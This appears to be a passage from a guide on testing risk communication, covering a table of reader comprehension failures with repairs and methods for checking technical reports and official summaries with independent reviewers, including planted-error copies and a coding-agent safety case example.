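A parent who acts on a wrong dose despite the notice may have missed the relevant sentence, misunderstood it, or failed to act on it. To find out which, the tester can point to the sentence, ask what it means, and then ask what the parent would do about it.

| Failure | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | People understand and follow the text but still choose badly | Add the fact and cut a less important one |
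| Unfound fact | People can explain the passage once someone points to it, but can't find it themselves | Move it to where they look first |
| Misunderstood fact | People find the passage but explain it wrongly | Replace the confusing term, or add a reason or an example |
| Understood but not usable | People explain the risk correctly but can't say what to do, or can't do it in time | Name an action that is possible at that moment, or deliver the warning earlier |
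| Believed too much | People apply a reassuring statement to uses it doesn't cover | Put the limit in the same sentence as the reassurance |
| Believed too little | People dismiss the text as legal protection, or extend a warning to safe uses | Give the evidence and its source, and say which uses the warning doesn't cover |

Adding explanation is the right fix for only some of these failures. If people can't find a fact, a longer text may make it even harder to find. After any change, the developer should test the new version on people who haven't seen the old one.

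### Testing a report on specialists

Specialists who call a report thorough may only mean that it is long. A better test is whether they can reproduce its conclusion or challenge it. The developer gives the report to several reviewers who did not work on the system and asks them to do three things without its help:

1. Recalculate the main figures from the published results.
2. Rerun part of a test using only the settings in the report.
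3. Identify the assumption most likely to overturn the conclusion, and say what evidence would settle the matter.

Every question that a reviewer has to ask the developer points to something missing from the report or too hard to find.

The developer can also give some reviewers the real report and others a copy with a planted error, such as a conclusion about patients that rests only on questions written by nurses. The results fit the same four cells as the saw palmetto study, because reviewers can accept or reject either the sound report or the flawed one. If they accept both equally often, they can't tell good evidence from bad. If they reject both, the report may contain too little evidence to support any conclusion.

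The developer should tell reviewers beforehand that some copies contain planted errors, so that nobody relies on a false figure. The warning will, however, make reviewers more watchful than usual. Ten reviewers are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, but if even one competent reviewer can't reproduce the main result, the developer should find out why before publishing.

The short version for officials needs its own decision test. In the coding agent example, an official reads the summary and a technical reviewer reads the full safety case, and each decides whether engineers must keep approving every change. If only the official would drop that check, the developer should ask why. The two may weigh speed and safety differently, or the official may not have understood from the summary that the company's own staff invented the attacks.
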